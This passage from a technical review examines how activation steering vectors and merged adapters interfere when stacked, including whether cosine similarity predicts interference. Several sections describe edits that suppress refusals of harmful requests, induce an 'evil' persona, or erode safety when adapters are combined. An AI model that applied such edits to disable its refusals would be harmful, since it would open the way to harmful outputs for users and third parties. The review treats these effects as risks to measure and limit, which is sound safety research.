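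Radevski and colleagues found an even larger gap on constraints such as language and word count. Their merged adapters succeeded 81.5 percent of the time on familiar pairs, compared with 1.6 percent for difference-in-means steering. On familiar triples, the rates were 58.4 and 0.6 percent. But the steered text was broken, with a quality rating of 1.1 out of 5, so the settings were probably unsuitable and the comparison is weak evidence of how well activation steering can work. Written instructions did better than the adapters on both pairs and triples, and reached 83.7 percent on triples.

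The merged adapters did much worse on the held-out pairs. These pairs were held out from the composition token's training, but the adapters were not trained on any pairs, so a lack of training on the held-out ones cannot explain the drop. Besides the greater difficulty of the held-out constraints, the cause may be weaker adapters or more interference when constraints conflict.

Whether an edit is trained may matter more than whether it changes the weights or the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* trained activation edits at the output of each block of the model. These edits came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. Training weight changes and activation edits together did better than training either alone. These results are mainly about task accuracy, so they don't show whether trained activation edits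 combine as well as adapters do.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the approaches more broadly, based on earlier research rather than new experiments. They rate LoRA adapters as composable, full fine-tuning as not composable, and steering as mixed, but describe these ratings as indicative rather than definitive. The evidence for the ratings is thin. They also say that combining several LoRA adapters cleanly remains challenging, and to support combining steering vectors they cite Ilharco and colleagues, who combined weight changes instead.

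### Safety after merging

An insurer that merges adapters for style also needs the model to keep refusing harmful requests. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists safety alignment among the uses of merging, and in the GPT-2 experiment, subtracting a task vector made the model less toxic. But that experiment used only one task vector, so it does not show whether the model would remain less toxic if others were added.

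The larger comparisons do not settle this question. Hitit and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging weights made models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Their own benchmarks include a test of truthfulness but none of refusals. Radevski and colleagues tested language, length and format, and *First-Order Steering* tested writing styles.

Refusals are worth testing on the final merged model, not only on its parts. Suppose the model refuses a request when some internal score is above zero, and a typical harmful request scores 3. If each of three style adapters lowers the score by 1.2, the model still refuses with any two of them active, at 0.6. With all three, the score falls to −0.6 and the model complies, a failure that tests of single adapters and pairs would have missed.

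Merging with TIES also risks weakening a safety adapter. The larger total decides each sign, so if the safety adapter makes small weight changes and another adapter makes large ones, TIES discards most of the safety changes that conflict with the other adapter's. The insurer could scale up the safety adapter's changes before merging, but would then have to check that the other constraints still hold.

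### What carries over to activations

The clearest lesson shared by weight merging and activation steering is that larger changes do more harm. Disentanglement error grows as task vectors get stronger, and the merging methods that moved the weights furthest did the most damage. In activation steering, large combined edits make the text incoherent. In both cases, a method that removes overlap can still do harm if it makes the total change much larger.

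OSRM's focus on real activations also applies to steering, but only when the steering is gated. A fixed vector adds the same shift whatever the input, so it has no response to reduce. A trained gate responds to its input, so other edits can disturb it. To limit this, one could choose the gate's weights w to be nearly perpendicular to the shifts that other edits usually cause. Unlike OSRM, this would work for constraints that share the same prompts, because the gate could still respond to the prompt itself.

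DARE does not carry over to steering vectors. Deleting 90 percent of a steering vector's entries and multiplying the rest by ten leaves a vector about 3.2 times as long, with a cosine of only 0.32 with the original. The random error is three times as large as the original vector. The same treatment works on a weight matrix because each output adds up contributions from thousands of entries, and their errors largely cancel. For a rank-one change with 4,000 inputs and a cosine of 0.3 between the change's input direction and the actual input, the error is only about 16 percent of the intended effect.

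The cross terms in LoRA merging have no counterpart in additive steering either, because a steering vector is not stored as a product.

The two approaches also differ in when an operator can change the combination of constraints. Ostermann and colleagues recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be global and persistent, and steering for behaviour that is temporary or depends on context. An insurer that always wants short, cautious replies in German could merge the adapters once. If customers choose the language and tone, it would have to store a merged model for each combination or keep the adapters separate and apply them as needed, which takes extra computation for every token. The insurer could switch steering vectors with almost no extra computation, even in the middle of a reply.

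## The case that stacking has limits no combination rule removes

A pessimistic view is that stacking edits does some damage however they are combined. On this view, every edit unintentionally changes some features, and these changes grow as edits accumulate. Single steering vectors are also too unreliable to build on, and each has side effects that a rule for combining vectors does not prevent.

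### How far ten vectors spill over

Suppose an operator adds ten mutually perpendicular vectors, each with strength 8, to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The combined edit has norm 8√10, or about 25. Its component along a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of that norm. The edit therefore moves the activation by about 0.4 along an unrelated direction, which is 5 percent of the distance each vector moves it along its own direction.

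The overall size of the edit is a bigger problem. In the Llama models that Gurgurov and colleagues steered, a typical activation had a norm of about 11.5. When the model rescales the activation after a large edit, the original activation's contribution shrinks. After one perpendicular edit of strength 8, the original activation's share of the total norm is 82 percent. After ten such edits, all perpendicular to one another, it is 41 percent. Deng saw a similar problem in practice, when three vectors added at twelve layers more than tripled the norm of the residual stream.

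Overlap between related features also limits stacking. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) measured overlaps between features that a model uses to describe images of simple objects. Features from the same category, such as two colours, had cosines of about 0.15, roughly ten times the level expected by chance. If an unwanted feature had a cosine of 0.15 with all ten steering vectors, the edit would push it by 10 × 8 × 0.15 = 12, more than the intended push of 8 along each vector.

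### Zhou's collapse threshold

Zhou argues that these overlaps impose a hard limit on how many features one can add. The argument starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Let n be the number of dimensions in the stream, m the number of features on the list, and k the number that an operator activates at once. The limit depends on the density γ = k/n and on the ratio δ = m/n. Zhou's appendix puts the collapse at the density where

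√γ + √( 2(δ − γ) log( e / ((δ − γ)√(2π)) ) ) = 1.

The first term represents the room the active features take up, and the second represents the room needed to keep the other features inactive. Above this density, according to Zhou, activating the chosen features unavoidably activates others.

The formula gives no threshold for the autoencoder in Zhou's own experiments, which has 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions (δ = 8). For any density between 0 and 1, the logarithm is negative, so the second term is the square root of a negative number. The main text instead has δ − γ in the numerator of the fraction inside the logarithm, which makes the second term larger than 5, so the sum cannot equal 1 either.

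The underlying condition is also too strict, because it requires an activation to have no positive dot product with any inactive feature. With eight times as many random features as dimensions, any activation has a positive dot product with about half of them, so even an activation with a single active feature fails the condition. A usable threshold has to allow small positive dot products with inactive features.

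Two steps in the explanation of how leaks grow also need correcting. Let u and v be the two edits and ρ = u·v their dot product. For an independent random feature d of norm 1, the average squared leak is

(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2ρ) / n.

Zhou derives the cross term 2ρ/n correctly, but then replaces 1/n with the typical cosine between two random features, about 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions this makes the cross term 64 times too large. For two edits of norm 1 with ρ = 0.15, the average squared leak should be 0.00056, but Zhou's version gives 0.0052.

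The other error concerns what Zhou calls the ratchet effect. A ReLU removes negative leaks, so they no longer cancel positive ones. If a leak is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s, its average after the ReLU is √s/√(2π). The square root is concave wherever s is positive, so by Jensen's inequality, random variation in ρ lowers the average leak. For example, the average of √s is 0.97 if s is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, but 1 if s is always 1. Zhou claims that the average leak is convex in ρ and that variation must therefore raise it, but the published second derivative is missing a minus sign.

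Part of the argument still holds after these corrections. A ReLU turns leaks that average zero into leaks with a positive average, and edits that point in similar directions leak more. Thresholds can also make accumulated leaks take effect abruptly. Suppose a feature switches on when it receives a push above 1. One vector of strength 8 has a typical leak of 0.125, so practically none of the 32,768 features would switch on by chance. With ten vectors, the typical leak is 0.4 and about 190 features would switch on. But they would exceed the threshold by only 0.13 on average, so it isn't clear that the model's replies would change much.

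Zhou's experiments do not settle this. They used Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that takes both images and text, and CLEVR, a collection of images of objects with known shapes, colours, materials and sizes. Zhou selected about 500 features that match such attributes, added random sets of them together, and measured how much of the result landed on other features. Zhou counted a set as collapsed once this share passed 0.1. Sets of real features collapsed slightly earlier than Zhou's theoretical curve predicts for random ones, but this share does not measure whether the model's replies became worse. Ten steering vectors in this model would also have a density of only 0.0024.

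To explain why deep models work at all, Zhou also suggests that feed-forward steps may clear out leaks between layers. If so, leaks from stacked edits might not keep accumulating through the network.

### Unreliable single vectors

A stack can also fail because the individual interventions in it are unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A steering vector's effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. Braun also cites earlier studies in which vectors that worked on average had no effect on some inputs or shifted the answer in the wrong direction.

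Braun found that the examples used to make a steering vector partly predict how reliably it works. A difference-in-means vector is the average of the differences between paired examples, and it worked more reliably when those differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose one behaviour has the differences (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both average to (1, 0), but each difference has a cosine of 0.96 with the average for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. Braun's result suggests that the first vector would be more reliable. Vectors also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction.

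Changing the prompts used to make the vectors did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Braun favours the explanation that some behaviours do not correspond to one straight direction. If so, no choice of strengths or angles would make a single vector reliable.

The table extends the earlier example, in which each constraint holds in 90 percent of replies, to other patterns of failure. The assumption is again that combining the constraints does not change that rate.

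| When failures occur | All three constraints hold | All ten constraints hold |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same reply | 70% | 0% |
| Independently | 73% | 35% |
| Always in the same replies | 90% | 90% |

If each of three constraints holds in 90 percent of replies, all three hold together in 70 to 90 percent. The rate is near 90 percent if the vectors all fail on the same unusual questions, and near 70 percent if each fails on different questions. For ten independent constraints to all hold in 90 percent of replies, each would need to hold in about 99 percent.

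These limits aren't specific to steering, since the same arithmetic applies to written instructions and adapters. That arithmetic assumes the parts stay fixed, but joint training can adjust them to one another, as it did with Gurgurov and colleagues' gates. An operator could use Braun's two measures to find weak vectors before stacking them.

### States that no prompt produces

A related concern is that steering puts a model into internal states that never arise in ordinary use, where its behaviour is hard to predict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state is almost always one that no prompt produces. Every prompt is a finite string of tokens, so one could in principle list every activation that prompts produce. Activation space is continuous, and the points on such a list take up none of its volume.

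Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no prompt exactly reproduces an activation shifted by a random vector or a difference-in-means vector. The proof builds on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. One can choose a vector that moves the activation exactly onto one that another prompt produces, but the two activations will almost surely differ again at the next token.

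However, the theorem concerns only exact matches. It would hold even for a shift of one billionth, which is far too small to matter. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a finite decimal, but some finite decimal is always extremely close to it. The theorem also applies to one vector as much as to ten, so it does not by itself show that stacking has limits.

In experiments, Mishra and colleagues steered three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using vectors that suppress refusals or induce an "evil" persona. They then searched for a prompt that would produce the same activations without steering, trying every token in the model's vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The closest prompt was usually the original, which produced the ordinary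 unsteered reply.

A prompt can still produce the same behaviour as steering, even if no prompt can produce the same activations. When 32 or 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers came before a new request, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model often complied, as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they were without any examples.

For stacking, the distance from natural activations probably matters more than the lack of an exact match. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this distance in a Qwen model putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. They gave each model ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, then used a steering vector to restore the task. As the natural change for comparison, they used the difference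 between the activations for the shuffled examples and for correct ones.

Shih and colleagues found that the steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they scaled the vectors down to the natural length, steering had almost no effect. If three constraints each needed an edit 26 times the natural length, and the edits were perpendicular to one another, the combined edit would be 45 times the natural length. But Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering had a strong effect there, so the ratios may be unusual.

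Their other experiment shows that an edit can work by changing a state the model uses. They fine-tuned a model to write down its progress through a sequence of moves, then edited the activation at one written step along only 16 directions. The model applied the next move to the edited state instead of the original one in 80 percent of cases in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. An ordinary steering vector for the same task was about twice as large as this edit, and most of it lay outside those 16 directions. But finding the directions required a task with known states and rules, and nobody has a comparable description of caution or concision.

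### Side effects of a single edit

Even a reliable vector may change behaviour that it was not meant to affect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested this with 18 datasets covering seven areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- bias, either implicit or explicit
- hallucination, either contradicting the supplied text or inventing facts
- social behaviour, such as uncritical agreement with the user
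- reasoning
- honesty and factual accuracy
- moral and political judgement

They count the two kinds of bias and the two kinds of hallucination separately, which makes nine "perspectives". They used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with one of five targets each time. The target was either to suppress refusals, as an attacker might, or to reduce one of the four kinds of bias and hallucination. They then measured how everything else changed.

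| Behaviour affected | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour | Up to 76% worse |
| Commonsense morality, when suppressing refusals | Up to 26% worse |
| Political views, when reducing hallucination | From 25% to the right to 28% to the left |
| Reasoning | Below 2% on average |

The first three rows show extreme cases. Changes in social behaviour and in moral and political judgement averaged above 10 percent in Llama and about 5 percent in the other two models. Suppressing refusals caused the most widespread side effects, but an insurer would have no reason to do that. Successful attempts to reduce hallucination generally had few side effects, though there were serious exceptions.

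The low figure for reasoning may understate the harm from steering. Siu and colleagues tested reasoning mainly with multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single token. They also discarded any vector that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and hallucination, but the side effects often more than doubled. Reasoning has more chances to fail when answers are longer or edits are stronger.

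The experiments steered one target at a time, so they do not show how side effects combine. Suppose three edits each change the same unrelated score by 5 points. If the effects simply add, the total change is 15 points when all three push the same way and 5 when one opposes the other two. A combination rule based only on the three steering vectors cannot predict which will happen. The direction of a side effect can also differ between models. Reducing one kind of hallucination made Gemma more left-leaning politically and Llama more right-leaning. The knowledge tests by Gurgurov and colleagues showed that stacking can also do far more damage than a single edit.

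### Limiting the side effects

Conditional steering applies an edit only when the prompt resembles those the edit was made for. It compares the prompt's activation with a stored vector and skips the edit if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. When used to suppress refusals in the SteeringSafety tests, it matched the stronger effect of the unfiltered edits while keeping side effects close to those of the filtered ones. It was also usually the most effective setting for reducing hallucination, with only slightly more side effects.

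Conditional steering worked poorly for bias, because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary prompts and the edit switched on too often. It also did not prevent all harm on prompts where the edit was supposed to act. When Siu and colleagues conditionally steered Llama against one kind of hallucination, the model refused fewer harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral questions. The insurer's constraints are a hard case for this method because German, concision and caution apply to nearly every question, so the condition would nearly always hold.

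Other methods change the edit itself. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) look at how steering disturbs attention. At each attention step, the model compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each earlier token, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. Adding a steering vector r to the query changes the gap between the scores of tokens i and j in proportion to

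r·(kᵢ − kⱼ),

where kᵢ and kⱼ are their keys. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to less useful ones. In one example, a steered model said that a mathematics problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

Their method, SKOP, uses ordinary tasks to find the main directions in which the keys of important and unimportant tokens differ. It then projects those directions out of the steering vector, but only in the 20 percent of attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) where the vector is most likely to cause such shifts. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first score rates how willing the model is to accept correction, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the mathematics test is GSM8K.

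| Method | Accepts correction | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.94 | 46.1 | 75.2 |
| Difference-in-means addition | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.0 |
| Conditional steering | 2.28 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| Query steering | 3.22 | 66.1 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 66.6 |

SKOP recovered most of the lost mathematical ability with almost no loss of steering. The comparison probably makes the other methods look more harmful than they need to be, because Luo and colleagues chose the strengths that gave the strongest steering, regardless of damage elsewhere. But SKOP also did better than plain query steering across the range of strengths they tried.

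Yu, Liu and colleagues (*STR*, 2026) instead change the part of the model that receives the edit. They replace one feed-forward step with a trained version that has many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. During training, they steer this replacement towards the desired behaviour and penalise any change in how the model responds to harmful requests. They then freeze it and make an ordinary steering vector for it.

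They tested this by steering models to accept correction and measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests from three collections not used in training. The figures below are for a steering vector trained only on the target behaviour.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 42.5% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 35.0% | 12.9% |

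STR removed about 90 percent of the increase in both models. Steering worked about as well as before in the smaller model and slightly better in the larger one. In the smaller model, ordinary steering had raised the score for accepting correction by less than 3 points, so the side effect was much larger than the benefit.

These results weaken the claim that side effects are unavoidable, but they come from steering one behaviour at a time. SKOP should work fairly well with several vectors, because the sum of vectors with no component along a direction has no component along it either. This holds only if every vector goes through the same projection in the same heads, but SKOP chooses the heads separately for each vector. The components left after projection could still add up to a large edit.

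STR offers less assurance for a stack. Yu and colleagues trained the replacement to withstand steering towards one behaviour and protect one other, refusal of harmful requests. A second steering vector could disturb the model in ways the training did not cover. The insurer would also need to protect its model's knowledge of insurance. It would have to choose what to protect before training, and then repeat the tests with all its vectors active.

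## Whether the angle between directions predicts interference

The cosine between two steering vectors measures how much two edits overlap at the layer where both occur. Kang and colleagues conjecture that it also predicts how the model will behave, and that nearly perpendicular vectors combine well. Advocates of joint training, however, expect even perpendicular edits to interfere, because gates and later layers respond to the whole activation.

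Whether the angle between directions predicts interference determines how much testing a combination of vectors needs. An insurer with twenty vectors can compute all 190 pairwise cosines almost instantly, without generating any text. If small cosines ensured compatibility, the insurer could use them to find conflicts before deployment. Otherwise, it has to generate and score replies for every pair and larger combination it may use.

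Adding an edit for German could reduce a model's caution in two ways. It could lower caution even when no caution edit is active, which is a cross-effect. It could also make the caution edit itself less effective, an interaction that would add to any cross-effect. Most of the experiments below steer one direction at a time, so they measure only cross-effects.

### Emotions that share a direction

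Some of the best evidence that cosines matter comes from a speech model. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) steered Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli made a difference-in-means vector for each of four emotions, using 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers. The steered model then read 720 emotionally neutral sentences aloud, and a classifier estimated the emotion in its voice.

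| Vector added | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Anger | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Happiness | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Sadness | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Surprise | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The anger and surprise vectors both made the voice sound happy, while the sadness vector worked as intended. To see whether the angles explained this, Kuli made each vector twice, from separate halves of the speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise. The two happiness vectors had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and happiness had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. The anger and happiness vectors were therefore almost as close to surprise as to the same emotion in other voices. The cosine between the two sadness vectors was 0.58 higher than the highest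 cosine between sadness and another emotion.

This comparison shows that a cosine of 0.60 is close to the highest value these recordings could give, although it might otherwise look like a moderate overlap. It also shows that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for each vector.

The cosines between the emotion vectors help explain why three of the emotions get mixed together, but less so which of the three is strongest in the voice. The anger vector was closest to the surprise vector, but with it the voice sounded happy about four times as strongly as it sounded surprised. Moshi's unsteered voice already leaned slightly towards happiness, which may account for the difference.

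Kuli then removed the main direction that the four vectors share. This lowered the cosine between anger and happiness at one layer from 0.69 to −0.56, but it cut the anger score from 0.18 to 0.02. Removing only half of the shared component raised the anger score to 0.29 and halved the happiness score. Surprise got worse in both cases. Part of what the emotions share evidently also makes an angry voice sound angry, so a lower cosine does not guarantee better control.

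### Other evidence that separation helps

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares directions that change a model's self-reported attitude to risk with directions that change the risks it takes. Directions were much more alike within each group than across the two groups. Removing the self-report directions from two kinds of behavioural direction preserved 97 and 92 percent of their effects on behaviour. In this case, geometrically separate directions also had separate effects. But the paper also notes that an effect can survive removing each group of directions in turn and still depend on their combined span. Pairwise checks can miss this overlap.

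*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) studies a similar question about a model's own representations rather than about steering. In most of its settings, the angles between concepts predicted errors on tasks that combine them. The most stable predictor was cumulative coherence, a measure from signal processing that adds up overlaps instead of taking the largest or the average.

Kang and colleagues found a looser link between larger cosines and weaker combinations. They give no correlation coefficient, even in their appendix, so the strength of the link is unknown.

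### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a model's behaviour. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream, adding a certain vector at layer 8 makes the model reply in Python code. Gradient descent can find a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that produces nearly the same activations at layer 16. It can then find a third perpendicular to both, and so on. This search found roughly 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that make the model write code.

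Geometry explains some of this. Let g be the direction to which code-writing is most sensitive. The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with g. The new vectors had norms of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. A vector of norm 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along g, the same as a vector of norm 7 with a cosine of 0.1. Two perpendicular vectors can therefore both affect code-writing if neither is perpendicular to g.

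This account is incomplete. When steered with the average of twenty such vectors, the model refused the request, as it would have done without steering. The average vector's push along g equals the mean push of the twenty, so on this account it should have produced code. The average of a set of these vectors did produce code when it was scaled back up to about their original norm. Later layers therefore seem to respond to more than the push along one direction.

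The search was designed to find vectors like these, so they may not be typical of vectors that people make for different behaviours. In a more ordinary case, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference to the user. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, but the traits still affected one another. The paper attributes this to a single tendency to act independently, which several different edits can change.

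Orthogonalising the vectors does not reliably prevent interference. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends it before steering several traits at one layer, but reports that interference remains, for example between warmth and sycophancy. Almost none of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic, and changing the angle between the vectors cannot supply the missing examples.

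### Geometry and the success of a single vector

Two further studies found that geometric measures failed to predict steering success. Both steered with one vector at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about interference.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to manipulating the user. They expected vectors to work better when the examples with and without the behaviour were further apart, but found a correlation of −0.045. With only 50 behaviours, that result is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.32 and 0.24, so it rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. It also conflicts with Braun, who found that steering was more reliable when the examples were better separated. Separation measures the distance between examples for a single behaviour, so neither result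 directly tests whether the angle between two behaviours' directions predicts interference.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, ask why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. For each prompt, they measured how adding an instruction to express a concept changed the activation, and how strongly they had to steer before the concept appeared in the reply. Pairs of prompts with similar activation changes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034).

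Their explanation is that each activation change mixes several overlapping concepts, and different mixtures can add up to the same change. They picture the change as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector usually has a component perpendicular to that axis, which can help or hinder the concept depending on the mixture. When they shrank this component, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. If they are right, the perpendicular component can affect the reply even though it looks irrelevant to the intended change. A cosine that predicted average behaviour well could then fail to predict behaviour on particular prompts.

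### Coupled behaviours

A more direct test is to steer one behaviour, measure another, and then repeat the experiment with the overlap removed. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, did this with behaviours they had linked on purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two behaviours, mixed with ordinary web text. They made three such models, each with a different character:

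- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
- Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.
- Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

After this training, the models showed none of these behaviours when asked ordinary questions. Hahm and colleagues then made a steering vector for the first behaviour of each pair and added it at each of the 32 layers in turn, at a range of strengths. They also made a vector for the second behaviour, subtracted the first vector's projection onto it, and steered again. The table shows the highest rate at which the second behaviour appeared.

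| Character | Second behaviour | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Prefers acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Discourages friendships | 70% | 60% |

The vectors could still produce the first behaviour in every reply after the overlap was gone. In the model without the document training, steering towards the first behaviour never produced the second, so the link between the behaviours came from that training. Making the two vectors exactly perpendicular did not remove the link. Instructing the trained models to show the first behaviour also produced the second in 45 to 56 percent of replies.

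The percentages are rough because each setting had only ten replies, and every difference in the table amounts to one reply. Each figure is also the maximum over many layers and strengths, and the best settings changed after the overlap was removed. The experiment shows that a cross-effect can survive at a cosine of zero, but it doesn't show that removing the overlap has no effect at a fixed layer and strength. The links between behaviours were also artificial, and those between behaviours that models learn from ordinary text may be weaker.

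### Abstention and refusal

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested two behaviours that models already have. Abstention means declining to answer because information is missing or the question makes no sense, while refusal means declining because answering would be unsafe. An insurer whose help desk too often replies that it cannot answer might well want less abstention.

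The abstention vector came from three sets of harmless questions, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable ones lacked evidence, posed unsolvable mathematics problems or rested on false premises. The vector is the main direction the three sets share. The refusal vector was the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. When the abstention vector was added, models mostly said that they lacked information or that the question was flawed, whereas with the refusal vector they mostly cited safety.

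Lim and colleagues then subtracted the abstention vector while giving the models 100 harmful requests. They repeated this after removing the abstention vector's component along the refusal vector and scaling the remainder to the abstention vector's original length. The table shows how often models gave a coherent reply instead of refusing, for the five models for which the cosine between the two vectors is known.

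| Model | Cosine | Full abstention vector | Refusal component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 88% | 87% |
| Hermes-3 | 0.26 | 97% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.30 | 89% | 43% |
| Tulu-3 | 0.32 | 91% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 100% | 42% |

Without steering, these rates were at most 5 percent, and random vectors of the same size raised them to at most 23 percent. An edit made entirely from harmless questions therefore disabled most refusals. In two Qwen models, the rates fell similarly after the removal, from 72 to 40 percent and from 97 to 64 percent.

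The rates after removal remain far above the unsteered rates in every model, so overlap with this refusal vector cannot explain the whole effect. But the large drops in the Gemma and Qwen models suggest that the overlap explains some of it. The model with the largest cosine also had the largest drop, but among the four models with cosines between 0.25 and 0.32, the drops range from 1 to 46 points, so the cosine gave little indication of how much the overlap mattered.

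Removing a component that small barely changes the vector. When the cosine is 0.25, the remaining vector has a cosine of √(1 − 0.25²), or 0.97, with the original, so it is not surprising that Llama's behaviour hardly changed. In Gemma-2, the remaining vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the original, yet the effect roughly halved. Lim and colleagues removed a component of similar size in both models, but Gemma-2's refusals depended on it far more.

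The effect also depends on which vector is corrected, even though the cosine is the same either way. In Llama, subtracting the refusal vector gave a non-refusal rate of 84 percent, which may include a few requests the model would have answered anyway. Removing the abstention component from the refusal vector lowered that rate to 65 percent, a drop of 19 points, compared with 1 point when the abstention vector was corrected instead.

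This test removes only one direction, but Wang and colleagues found that refusals in general contexts may involve more than five. The abstention vector could therefore still overlap with refusal directions that the single refusal vector misses. Comparing subspaces might predict the results better than one cosine, but it would require knowing which directions to include.

### When one persona dominates a blend

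The cosine between two vectors is also symmetric, so it does not show which behaviour will dominate when the two conflict. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) examined this in *Creative Collision* by blending two film-director personas in a 14-billion-parameter model. They made one vector from scenes in Steven Spielberg's films and one from scenes in Martin Scorsese's. At the layer where each had its strongest effect on moral tone, the vectors had a cosine of about 0.29. They scaled both vectors to norm 1 and mixed them in different proportions while the model wrote short scenes.

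A blend of 25 percent Spielberg and 75 percent Scorsese pushes the activation by 0.82 along the Scorsese vector and 0.47 along the Spielberg vector. A classifier trained to tell the two styles apart gave the resulting scenes a 97 percent probability of being Spielberg's, although the geometry alone suggests that Scorsese's style should dominate.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest that training has already given the model a preference for optimistic stories, which the Scorsese vector has to overcome. A simpler explanation is that the Scorsese vector did not work well. Even with that vector at full strength and no Spielberg vector in the mix, the classifier gave Spielberg a probability of 49 percent. Sahoo and Shenk argue that strength does not explain Spielberg's dominance because it persisted at four overall strengths, but they changed the strength of both vectors together, so the Scorsese vector could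 still have been the weaker one. The result is therefore poor evidence that two working vectors conflict, and it shows why it helps to check each vector alone before blaming a failure on their combination.

### What a cosine is good for

A small cosine is not sufficient for compatibility. Hahm and colleagues made it exactly zero and the cross-effect remained.

Low cosine similarity isn't necessary for vectors to have distinct effects either. Kang and colleagues' vectors for different languages have cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 at early layers, where language steering works best, yet the German vector still produces German and the Spanish vector still produces Spanish. Both vectors subtract the average activation for English, so much of what they share may represent "not English", and the smaller remainder selects the language. In Moshi, vectors with similar overlap mostly failed to select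 the right emotion, so the same cosine can reflect either a harmless shared component or a serious confusion.

The angle is still useful at the point where the edits enter the model. If two vectors overlap there, an operator can use their cosine to calculate exactly how to adjust the strengths to restore each intended push. If the cosine is close to −1, the correction will need a very large edit. Kuli's method of making each vector twice adds another check. If a caution vector is almost as close to the concision vector as to a second caution vector made from other texts, the insurer needs better examples before it tries to combine the vectors.

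The effect of the edited activation after injection depends on how the later layers have learned to process it, and the angle between the two vectors gives no information about this. A low cosine suggests little overlap at injection, but it does not make testing the combination unnecessary.

### Measuring the interaction instead

A better screen runs the model on the same held-out prompts under four conditions: no edit, each edit alone, and both edits. Let f be the caution score, a the German edit and b the caution edit. The four averages then separate the two ways in which German can affect caution:

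f(h + a + b) − f(h + b) = [f(h + a) − f(h)] + interaction.

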